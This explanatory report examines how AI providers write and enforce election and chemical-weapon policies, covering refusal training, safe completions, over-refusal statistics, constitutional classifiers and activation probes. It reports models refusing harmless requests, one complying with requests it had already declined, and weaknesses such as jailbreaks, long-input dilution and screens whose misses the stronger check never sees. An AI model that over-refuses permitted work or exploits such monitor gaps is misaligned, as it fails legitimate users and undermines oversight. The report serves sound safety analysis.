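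Anthropic has some evidence that violations are rare. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations on Claude.ai concerned elections or voting, and about 0.002% included requests that broke the company's election rules. The ratio is roughly one violation for every 250 conversations about elections, which supports Anthropic's view that a blanket restriction would mostly affect legitimate use.

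The 0.002% figure is imprecise because, in a sample of this size, it represents only about five conversations. It also depends on the company's rules. An honest request for a hundred campaign texts breaks OpenAI's rule but not necessarily Anthropic's, so OpenAI could count more violations in the same conversations. Like Anthropic's enforcement count for 2024, the figure leaves out any misuse that the company failed to recognise.

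### Five hard cases

Suppose a volunteer asks for fifty versions of a letter supporting a candidate for mayor, each adapted to a different neighbourhood. OpenAI's rule forbids this because the letters are segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if the volunteer is unpaid, tells the truth and reads every letter before posting it. A request for two or three versions is less clear, because OpenAI doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled". A letter that only reminds people to vote and favours nobody falls outside the definition of campaigning.

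Anthropic's policy allows the volunteer to send all fifty letters under their own name, but not to make them look as though fifty residents wrote them independently. That would be astroturfing, or faked grassroots support, which Anthropic forbids because it misleads people about how widely a view is held. Google's test of intent to deceive supports the same distinction, though Google has no clause specifically on astroturfing. The volunteer might not say how the letters will be signed, so Claude could receive the same request in both cases.

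Viewers may mistake a satirical picture of a candidate for a real one. Google's policy is the most accommodating, since it forbids impersonation only when it is undisclosed and intended to deceive. Google also says it "may" make exceptions for artistic work, but an artist can't count on one. OpenAI forbids using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". This rule should allow an obvious cartoon but not a photorealistic image of the candidate taking a bribe, even one meant as a joke. OpenAI's policy has no general exemption for satire, and a picture that a user turns into a series of attack posts could also count as scaled campaign messaging.

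Anthropic's models do not generate images, but the company's rules would apply to someone who asked Claude for a satirical speech or a mock campaign website. The rules' section on disinformation permits "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". The section on democratic processes has no such exemption, but it concerns content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate or news outlet, and labelled satire does not give that impression. It is unclear whether the rules allow unlabelled satire that most readers would recognise as satire.

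A consultant who writes opinion articles for a client and hides who is paying breaks Anthropic's policy. Since November, the company has prohibited attempts to "misrepresent or intentionally conceal the sponsorship" of messages intended to influence the public or officials. Ghostwriting is still allowed if the audience learns about the sponsor. The consultant doesn't have to name the client to Claude, as long as the published article discloses the payment. Naming the client to Claude but leaving the payment out of the article would break the rule, though Anthropic couldn't tell from the conversation unless the consultant mentioned the plan.

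OpenAI's rules leave more of this case open. If the articles are part of a lobbying effort, the ban on lobbying applies whether or not the client is secret, but the help article defines only campaigning, not lobbying. If an article is addressed to the general public, only the broad ban on deceiving people remains. Google forbids users to pass off generated text as entirely human work in order to deceive, but that rule covers who wrote the article, not who paid for it. Google's catch-all clause on "other deceptive actions" might apply.

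All three companies' policies allow a teacher to ask about a historical gas attack. Google mentions educational considerations among its possible exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic have no educational exemption in their weapons rules, but a lesson on why an attack happened, whom it killed and how governments responded doesn't need one, because it doesn't involve developing, obtaining or using a weapon. None of the policies specifies how much technical detail the teacher may have, so that depends on the model and the filters. For example, a class might reasonably ask why an attack killed fewer people than the attackers intended. A general answer would explain the history, but a sufficiently exact one would start to correct the attackers' mistakes.

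The weapons rules again don't stop a clinician from asking how to treat nerve-agent poisoning, since treating a victim is the opposite of what they forbid. Anthropic's medical rules do apply, and their requirements depend on how specific the question is. They add no conditions to a general explanation of how treatment works. If the clinician asks which dose to give a particular patient, the answer counts as a high-risk recommendation. A qualified person, who can be the clinician, must then review it, and the patient must be told that AI was involved. Anthropic makes no exception for an emergency in which the patient is unconscious. OpenAI asks for human review before anyone automates high-stakes medical actions, and a doctor who reads the answer and makes the decision has already provided that review.

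The clinician may still get no answer, because the name of the agent can trigger a filter whatever the reason for the question. Anthropic acknowledges that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Its verification programme for the life sciences might help a hospital that applies in advance, depending on the eligibility criteria, but it would do little for a doctor who is already treating a poisoned patient.

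## Training the model to decline

Providers write their usage policies for people, and publishing a policy doesn't make a model follow it, so the developer has to train the model to decline. This training changes what the model will do much more than what it can do. Anthropic keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, with reduced training against harmful behaviour, to measure their raw abilities. When Anthropic told such a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 to depress turnout for a candidate in a simulated influence campaign, it scored a median of 29.5 points out of 32. The fully trained version refused the task. The ability evidently remains after training, which gives attackers a reason to try jailbreaks.

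### From written rules to trained behaviour

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5. OpenAI first writes a specification for each category of risky request, setting out what makes an answer safe or unsafe. It then gives a reasoning model the specification and a user's request, and tells it to consult the specification before answering. The model writes out its reasoning and then an answer. A second model, which also has the specification, filters out the unsafe answers.

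OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining examples, but removes the specification from the prompt. The model therefore has to learn the rules well enough to apply them without being shown them.

Examples can't cover every request, so the next stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers many requests, other models score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Anthropic describes a similar method for political even-handedness. It states the principle in a document called Claude's constitution, rewards answers that reflect the values it wants, and repeats the principle in the system prompt.

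A system prompt only helps if the user can't override it with a new instruction. OpenAI trains its models to rank system messages above app developers' instructions, and developers' instructions above users' messages, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The card adds that system prompts are easy to change but affect a model's answers less than training does. Still, Anthropic's figures suggest that a system prompt can remove many of the failures that remain after training.

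| Model | Harmless responses to harmful requests, without and with system prompt | Harmless requests refused, without and with system prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% → 99.53% | 0% → 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% → 98.54% | 0.09% → 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% → 99.20% | 0.59% → 1.54% |

These tests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, so they aren't specific to elections or weapons. All three models became more likely to refuse harmless requests. The tradeoff looks good for Fable 5.1, which began to refuse about one harmless request in 300, while the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response fell from 5.33% to 0.47%. The comparison is clearest for this model because it always reasons before answering. For Opus 5, Anthropic combined results with and without reasoning in the first figure of each pair but not the second.

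Apps that other companies build on Claude don't include Claude.ai's instructions, so their developers have to write their own or accept failure rates closer to the first figure in each pair.

### From flat refusals to safe completions

Early refusal training taught models to either answer a request in full or decline it. Yuan and colleagues show how this can go wrong. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the same technical details about fireworks in two slightly different wordings. It answered one in full and refused the other. The training had taught it to react to the apparent intent of the question, although the danger lay in the details of the answer.

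For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to what it calls safe completions. The model can answer in full, give only general information that stays within the safety rules, or decline with a brief reason and suggest an alternative. OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match, and the main test is now whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, for example by giving steps, troubleshooting or sensitive data. If the user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information it would otherwise give.

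The reward for each answer is its helpfulness multiplied by its safety, both on a scale from 0 to 1. In an invented example, a complete set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A curt refusal scores 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that refers the user to a qualified professional might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Because the scores are multiplied, helpfulness can't make up for a severe violation, and the model also gains little by refusing everything.

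Partial answers suit chemistry because the risk of an answer about a dangerous substance often depends on its level of detail. A warehouse manager might ask what would happen if stored pesticides leaked, and a flat refusal would deny the manager safety advice. The model can instead describe the symptoms of exposure, explain when to evacuate and recommend calling the emergency services, while leaving out details that might help an attacker expose more people.

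The closest published evidence comes from biology. Yuan and colleagues tested 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless. They found that a model trained to give safe completions was as safe as an otherwise identical model trained to refuse, and scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. They also compared GPT-5's thinking model with o3. Among the answers that graders marked unsafe, 14.7% of GPT-5's and 42.7% of o3's had moderate or high potential for harm. GPT-5 is also a more capable model, so the new training may not explain all of the difference.

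Most of these results rely on AI graders, but human reviewers reached similar conclusions. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for its refusal-trained counterpart. They judged the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. These reviewers were recruited for their record on general office tasks, so they probably couldn't tell whether a technical detail would help someone build a weapon.

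A model can also decline only the harmful part of an election request. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 for a scene in a novel that involved a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model helped with the scene but left out the text of the call, explaining that the text would work just as well outside the novel.

A longer refusal can also reveal too much. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 repeatedly refused to write a list of supporters with invented identities, but described how someone could put one together. Anthropic also found that Opus 5 explained its refusal to help with coordinated fake posting in enough detail to hint at how platforms detect such posting. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious version of the idea, in which the model still refuses what it would have refused before but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives.

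### How Claude did on election requests

Anthropic's April 2026 tests used 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half were harmful, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign content or civic resources. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8% of them, or about one mistake. Anthropic didn't say in its announcement whether Sonnet helped with a harmful request or refused a legitimate one.

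Real manipulators are unlikely to put their whole plan in one message, so Anthropic also simulated longer conversations that followed the step-by-step tactics of an influence operation. In these conversations, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. These scores are more informative than those on the 600-prompt test, which are close to the maximum.

Later models showed much the same pattern. In July, Opus 5 declined all 300 harmful election prompts. Anthropic also introduced a set of 120 longer election conversations, on topics such as psychological targeting of voters and fabricated claims designed to go viral. Opus 5 handled 91% of these appropriately, both with and without Claude.ai's system prompt. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 90% without the system prompt and 88% with it, a difference well within the margin of error. The system prompt had removed most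 of the failures in the general single-message tests, but it made no clear difference in these longer conversations.

Anthropic also replaced its test conversations about influence operations in September. The new set includes requests for work that looks ordinary on its own, such as debugging code or sorting posts, and partial help towards a harmful goal counts as a failure, so scores on it are not comparable with April's 94% and 90%. In one of these conversations, Mythos 5.1 helped with the legitimate messaging for a social media campaign but declined to write the posting schedule and fake account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

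### What a perfect score leaves open

Opus 4.7 scored 100% because it handled all 300 harmful prompts correctly. If its true failure rate on such prompts were 1%, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting that score (0.99^300). The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

Even that limit applies only to prompts like the ones in the test. An attacker can keep rewording a request until something works, so the attacker's requests are quite unlike a random sample. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI similarly cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

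Repeated attempts matter more when the model fails more often. Suppose 6% of attempts at an influence task succeed, the share of conversations that Opus 4.7 did not handle appropriately. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 1 − 0.94^10, or about 46%. At Sonnet 4.6's rate of 10%, it is about 65%.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which may well be wrong. If the model always fails on a few kinds of task and never on the others, repeating an attempt doesn't change the result. If the attacker learns from each refusal, the chance of success could be higher than 46%.

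A response can also be inappropriate without giving harmful help. In its recent system cards, Anthropic counts a conversation as appropriate only if the model behaves well throughout, so a conversation can fail because of one poor reply even if the attacker got nothing useful. The 46% therefore illustrates how small failure rates add up, not how often a manipulator would succeed.

### OpenAI's hard examples and simulated deployments

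OpenAI's tests had also become too easy. Its recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard set of forbidden requests, so in 2025 it introduced "production benchmarks", which resemble difficult conversations from real use, in several languages and often with many exchanges. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI built the benchmarks around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and ran them without filters or other system-level safeguards. GPT-5.6 performed about as well as earlier thinking models, except on gore.

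OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic, and that scores from different system cards are hard to compare because the policies, graders and test questions change. The main measure records only whether an answer was unsafe, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

To estimate how often GPT-5.6 Sol would fail in ordinary use, OpenAI simulated its release. It took a random sample of past conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write a replacement. An automated grader then labelled the replacements. OpenAI predicted, for example, that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy. It checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 and comparing the results with that model's actual record. The estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more in the rarer categories.

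OpenAI acknowledges that its automated labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour and that people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The sample also left out conversations with images and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and a careful attacker might well be one of those users.

The main difficulty with chemical weapons is that serious requests for help are rare. If one message in a million were such a request, a sample of 100,000 would probably contain none. This kind of simulation is useful for common problems such as harassment, but for weapons there is no real substitute for difficult prompts written by people who know the subject.

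### Refusing too much

Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request because it resembles a forbidden one. Testers measure it by giving a model harmless prompts on sensitive subjects and counting how many it declines. *claude opus 4 5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, quotes Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, which refused 0.23% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that these refusals occurred mainly on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, so some groups of users, such as chemistry teachers, could be refused far more often than the overall rate suggests.

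Refusal rates depend heavily on the choice of prompts. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biological research questions, found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign ones. That figure comes from only 12 prompts, each tried five times, and Anthropic's biology filters may account for some of the refusals.

Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused only 0.6% of all the questions in the same test, including borderline ones. A low rate helps researchers, but it could also mean that a model isn't cautious when it should be. The rate can also change with the framing of the questions, and one such change raised Nova Pro's to 86.7%.

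Refusals are also hard to count. Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" can miscount them, because some models apologise and then answer, while others decline in a conversational way. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) compared this method with judgments of the whole answer. The phrase search overstated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate, giving 32.8% when the judged rate was 20.9%, and understated Claude Opus 5's, giving 7.0% when the judged rate was 11.5%.

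The study also separated refusals by the model from blocks by the provider's classifiers. On OR-Bench-Hard, a public set of harmless prompts that models often mistake for harmful ones, the classifiers blocked 17.4% of requests to Opus 5 and the model itself declined another 6.2%. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent over-refusals therefore came from the classifiers, and retraining the model would not have fixed those.

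### Why training cannot remove both errors

Better training can reduce both harmful answers and needless refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. This is possible when the conversation contains enough information to tell a harmful request from a legitimate one and the older model misjudged the request.

Some requests don't show whether the sender intends harm. If 1,000 people send the same technical question about a toxic chemical and five of them want to hurt someone, a model that answers in full helps all five, while one that refuses turns away 995 people with good reasons to ask. The model can't treat the two groups differently because their messages are identical, and more training on the text won't change that.

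A safe completion gives everyone the harmless part of the answer, which reduces the harm from both wrongly refusing and wrongly helping. But a specialist who needs the withheld detail still goes without it, and the general part may be of some use to an attacker. How strict the model should be depends on how bad each error would be, so a provider can accept far more needless refusals over chemical weapons than over campaign emails.

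A longer conversation may reveal more about the user's purpose, but this helps only if the model's responses take it into account. Anthropic's reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes complied with requests it had already declined.

The provider can also give the model information from outside the conversation. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests when the company has flagged the user as potentially high-risk. This lets the model be stricter with those users without refusing more requests from everyone else. But users flagged by mistake will get more refusals, and an attacker with a new account may not be flagged.

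## Blocking chemical-weapon content while the model answers

A trained model still answers some requests it should decline, so providers run separate classifiers that can cut off an answer while the model is writing it. Anthropic has published the most detail about how these classifiers work, how much computing power they use and how often they stop harmless conversations.

### From written rules to a filter

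Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the chatbot may and may not provide. This document is separate from the constitution that sets out Claude's values. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, for example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals. Schedule 1 is the strictest list in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans chemical weapons, and it covers nerve agents and other substances with very few peaceful uses.

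Anthropic then turns the rules into training examples by having a language model write conversations, some that the rules allow and some that they forbid. It uses a model because real requests for help with a chemical weapon are too rare to supply enough examples. The permitted conversations matter just as much, because a classifier trained only on dangerous chemistry could learn to flag all chemistry. If the company changes a rule, it can generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

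Anthropic then trains a smaller language model, called a classifier, on these examples to score how likely new text is to be forbidden. In the 2025 system, one classifier checked the user's question and another checked the answer as it appeared.

Finally, the company chooses a threshold, the score above which the system blocks content. In a hypothetical example, a question about how pesticides affect the nervous system scores 0.30 and a request for production instructions scores 0.97. A threshold of 0.90 blocks only the request for instructions, while 0.20 blocks both.

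To compare several designs fairly in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) generally set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. With the refusal rate for ordinary users fixed, they then measured how many attacks each classifier caught.

The first version worked but needed a lot of extra computing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood long testing but refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in every 260 requests. It also required 23.7% more computing, which is a lot for a check that almost never finds anything.

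### Reading the answer alongside the question

A filter that checks only the model's answer can miss its subject. "Double the quantity and keep the temperature steady" could come from a jam recipe or from instructions for a nerve agent, and only the earlier conversation shows which one it is.

Anthropic therefore replaced the two filters with a single "exchange classifier". It first checks only the question. Then, as the model writes, it checks each new batch of tokens (words or parts of words) together with the conversation so far. If the score crosses the threshold partway through an answer, the system blocks the rest.

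Testers found about half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as in the older system, but filtering took 50% more computation because a larger model had to process every answer.

### A cheap screen before the stronger check

Most conversations are obviously harmless, so running the best classifier on all of them wastes computing power. Cunningham and colleagues first screened every exchange with a lighter classifier, about a third of the size of the stronger one and needing about a third of the computing power. It passed roughly 10% of exchanges to the stronger classifier to judge.

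If the stronger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, running the lighter one on every exchange and the stronger one on a tenth of them uses an average of 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. The complete system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a good part of that reduction came from switching to a newer, more efficient model for the stronger check.

The first stage can flag far more exchanges than a filter that blocks directly, because a false alarm uses some extra computing but doesn't cause a refusal. Flagging one exchange in ten is acceptable at this stage, whereas blocking that many would make the product unusable.

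*Exstill* (2026), an overview of these systems, notes a weakness in this arrangement: the stronger classifier never checks exchanges that the screen does not flag. If a hypothetical screen flags 97% of dangerous exchanges and the second stage catches 98% of those, the two together catch 0.97 × 0.98, or about 95%. Improving the second stage can never raise the total above 97%. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks its testers had collected.

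In this design, the screen accounted for about 77% of the total compute because it ran on everything. Any large further saving required a screen that used less compute.

### A probe inside the model

As a language model processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Normally it uses them to produce the next token and then discards them. A probe is a small formula that uses these numbers to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. Because the model has already computed the activations, the probe requires almost no extra computation.

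Anthropic's probe calculates the following at each token:

pₜ = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here t is the token's position in the conversation, and ψₜ is the list of activations at that position. W is a list of weights, one for each activation, which the probe learns in training. The expression Wᵀψₜ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b, also learned, shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. The result, pₜ, is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given everything up to that token.

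Suppose there are only two activations, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1, and b is −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which the sigmoid turns into about 0.82. Real probes use many more activations. For a mid-sized open model that Cunningham and colleagues take as an example, a probe on every layer would use 188,416 activations per token. This takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

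A single token can produce a high score by accident, perhaps because a history essay names a nerve agent. The probe therefore averages over neighbouring tokens. If zₜ is the total before the sigmoid, the smoothed total in training is the mean over a window of 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

In another invented example, 15 tokens each have a total of −4 and one has +6. The last token would score above 0.99 by itself, but the average of all 16 is about −3.4, which gives a score of only 0.03. If all 16 tokens each have a total of +2, the score is 0.88. Averaging therefore limits the effect of one alarming word but still gives a high score to a sustained passage of instructions.

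In live use, Anthropic replaces the window with a running average, sₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)sₜ₋₁, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the influence of older tokens shrinks. This is more convenient because the system stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16.

Each example used to train the probe has one label for the whole exchange, but a dangerous exchange often starts harmlessly. Two conversations might open with the same ten sentences about laboratory safety before one turns to weapons. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to score the shared opening at about 0.5.

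Anthropic avoids this by weighting the error at each token in proportion to e^(z̄ₜ/τ), with the constant τ set to 1. Tokens that look harmful then count far more than tokens that look harmless. Training therefore barely penalizes the probe for rating the opening as safe, but penalizes it heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation. The heavy penalty suits the system because one flag is enough to cut off an answer.

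In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract weapons information, the probe performed almost as well as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which matters a lot for chemists.

### What the final system costs

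In the final design, the probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the Haiku-based classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025, as a trial alongside the live service. It flagged 0.05% of requests. Anthropic says the system adds about 1% to the computing needed for traffic to the larger Claude Opus 4, and its testers found no universal jailbreak. The table compares the four designs, with computing measured relative to the separate question and answer filters.

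| Design | Computing cost of the filters | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate question and answer filters | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Light screen, then stronger check | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined check | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Anthropic emphasises in its announcement that the refusal rate fell from 0.38% in the 2025 system to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older two-filter design, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. Most of the improvement in refusals therefore seems to come from better training or different thresholds, not from the new architecture. The final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it, perhaps because the probe has trouble with harmless science. The clear gain is that it needs less compute, which makes it practical to filter all traffic and not only traffic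 to the most dangerous models.

The rules behind these classifiers and the questions used to test them covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The published error rates combine all four, so they could hide a weakness specific to chemistry. They also don't show which weapons a particular Claude product filters for. The filters on Opus 4, for example, covered only biology at first.

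### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI also uses two stages, but the first detects a topic rather than an attack. OpenAI introduced this design with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, when the topic was biology, and applied it to all of the agent's traffic.

The second stage judged the answers using a list of biological threats, which OpenAI divided into three main classes. Weaponisation covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. High-risk dual use covers practical help with designing, growing or deploying a "self-replicating biological agent", even if the purpose is a vaccine. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations. No chemical weapon fits the high-risk dual-use class, since chemicals don't reproduce. The classes therefore gave the monitor little basis for judging, say, a question about scaling up production of a toxic compound.

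By July 2026, the first stage of the GPT-5.6 monitor checked for content about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. The second stage, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, is a model trained to identify which part of the threat list an answer falls under. It blocks the answer if that part is high-risk. An ordinary chemistry question may therefore set off the first stage without affecting the person who asked it.

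The activation classifiers on the two larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, analyze the model's internal numbers, much as Anthropic's probe does. If they find signs that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The answer then continues or ends there. This is a sensible way to handle false alarms, since most should only delay the answer briefly. The pause also reduces the risk that someone reads dangerous material before the system blocks it.

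OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because the activation patterns differ. It uses the pausing system for what it calls "higher risk use cases", but doesn't list them. In a later account of its preparations for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it added the activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse, so it is unclear how much they help block chemical-weapon content.

OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra in September. The two cheaper GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, use the same safeguards as GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, so GPT-6 Luna still runs without activation classifiers.

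OpenAI reports 94.8% recall for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, but no separate figure for chemistry. In another test, red-teamers attempted six tasks based on scenarios with entirely new threats, and the safeguards caught 93.5% of their key prompts.

The biology figure may not hold for chemistry. The first stage has to recognise different vocabulary, and dangerous chemistry overlaps more with everyday subjects such as cleaning, farming and pest control. The test material also combined borderline cases from real use, conversations OpenAI's investigators had found, and synthetic examples, so the figure doesn't measure the share of dangerous requests that the monitors catch in practice.

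OpenAI published these recall figures without the share of ordinary traffic that its monitors block. Anthropic published the share for its own system but no comparable recall figure. Readers can't tell from either number alone how many of the blocked conversations were dangerous.

### Google's probes

Google DeepMind uses probes in production on its Gemini models, but to guard against cyberattacks, not chemical weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how these probes work. They examine only the user's input, and the paper leaves checks on the model's answers to future work.

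Google's design uses two thresholds for the probe's score. The system treats a request as harmless if its score is below the lower threshold and as an attack if its score is above the upper one. Only requests with scores in between go to a full language model. With about 8% of cases going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The researchers chose the thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of false positives and false negatives, with false positives weighted more heavily.

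This differs from Anthropic's system, where a high probe score always leads to a second check. Google's approach saves computing on the clearest cases, but no second stage corrects the probe when it is confidently wrong.

The main difficulty was long inputs. A probe trained on short prompts did poorly when someone buried a harmful request in a long document. If the probe averages over the whole text, a few dangerous sentences barely change the result. Kramár and colleagues had better results with designs that used the highest score anywhere in the text, or the highest average over any stretch of ten tokens.

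This finding also matters for Anthropic's results, because Anthropic cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens when it compared its probe with other classifiers. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the probe performs on very long conversations. Smoothing over a short stretch should help, because it keeps thousands of harmless tokens from masking a dangerous passage.

Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its answers. Some caution seems warranted, because Google's techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapted to the defence.

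Kramár and colleagues expect many of their findings to apply to other kinds of misuse. That is plausible for the engineering, such as handling long inputs and dividing work between a probe and a larger model, but less so for the error rates. Harmful cybersecurity requests closely resemble common programming requests, whereas most people never ask about anything close to a nerve agent. Chemical-weapon content could therefore be easier to filter for the general public, though not for people who work with toxic substances.

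### What a flag means when attackers are rare

Suppose a chatbot service handles a billion exchanges a day, 100 of which are dangerous. Its classifier catches 95% of the dangerous exchanges and flags 0.05% of all exchanges. These numbers are invented, but the 95% is similar to OpenAI's figure for biology, and the 0.05% is similar to Anthropic's for real traffic.

The classifier flags 500,000 exchanges a day, of which 95 are dangerous, and misses another five dangerous ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 0.019%, or about one in 5,300.

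The general formula is:

precision = recall × share of exchanges that are dangerous ÷ share of exchanges flagged

The example shows why better detection barely helps. Raising recall to 100% would add only five correct flags and raise precision from 0.019% to 0.020%. Cutting the number of flags has more effect. But for half of all flags to be correct, the classifier could flag only 190 exchanges a day, or about one in 5.3 million, compared with one in 2,000 in the example.

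Blocking can still make sense at this level of precision. If each false alarm takes up five minutes of someone's time, users lose about 41,700 hours a day, or roughly 440 hours for each dangerous exchange that the classifier stops. That seems justified if the exchange would have brought someone much closer to a working weapon, but not if the person could have found the same information in a library. This is one reason to keep the forbidden list narrow.

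The five missed exchanges matter less if an attacker needs help many times, unless they have a universal jailbreak that keeps getting past the classifier.

At five minutes per flag, having people check all 500,000 would take about 5,200 reviewers working eight hours a day. Each would see a real case about once every 55 working days, and after so many innocent chemistry questions, a tired reviewer might well dismiss it. Banning users automatically after a single flag would be far worse, since nearly everyone banned would be innocent.

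A provider therefore has to narrow down the flags before people review them, for example by looking for repeated flags from the same account. If false alarms were random, a user who sent ten harmless messages would have about a one in 90,000 chance of being flagged more than once, while someone who sent ten dangerous messages would almost certainly be flagged several times.

But some users trigger false alarms more often than others. A toxicologist may ask about poisons every working day, and the classifier may flag many of those questions for the same reason. Repeated flags therefore distinguish attackers from the general public quite well, but much less reliably from people who study dangerous substances for a living.

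### Who gets blocked by mistake

An average false-alarm rate of 0.05% is negligible for most users, but the burden can still be heavy for a small group. If chemists and toxicologists accounted for one in every thousand exchanges in the example, or a million a day, and a fifth of the false alarms fell on them, the classifier would block about 10% of their exchanges, compared with 0.04% of everyone else's.

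These numbers are also invented, but there are good reasons to expect a similar pattern. The probe raised extra flags on harmless science, and Anthropic's classifiers blocked many of the harmless but dangerous-looking prompts in the *Door-in-the-Face* study. Working scientists ask more questions like those than the public does, though they surely ask other kinds too.

A company can miss the problem because of how it sets its threshold. If the target is to refuse no more than 0.1% of WildChat conversations, a classifier can meet it even if most of those refusals fall on the few chemistry questions in the collection. A better test would add questions from working chemists, poison specialists and teachers, with a separate refusal limit for each group. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using training data closer to real use and synthetic examples near the boundary between allowed and forbidden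 requests. Both could reduce false alarms without making the filter more lenient towards attackers.

A block usually delays an industrial chemist, who can rephrase the question, look in a handbook or use another chatbot. But people who are blocked repeatedly may also start to avoid the tool for anything involving toxic substances, including questions about safe storage. A refusal count wouldn't include the questions they no longer ask.

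OpenAI's limits on help with toxins and restricted processes also affect legitimate researchers. Exempting vetted users can help, but OpenAI's exemption scheme in this area is for life-science organisations, which leaves out much of the chemical industry.

Because the classifiers work while the model is writing, they can cut off an answer about treating a poisoned patient after the symptoms but before the treatment. A clinician may have no time to rephrase the question, and an incomplete answer could be worse than none if the reader doesn't realise that something is missing. A provider could at least state clearly that a safety filter interrupted the answer and show the number of a poison information centre.

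Teachers should have less trouble, since Anthropic's rules permit homework help and general explanations. Problems are more likely when a lesson calls for technical detail. The exchange classifier can take into account that someone asked for a lesson plan, but it shouldn't give this much weight, because an attacker can ask for one too. An honest teacher has no good way to prove that the lesson is real.

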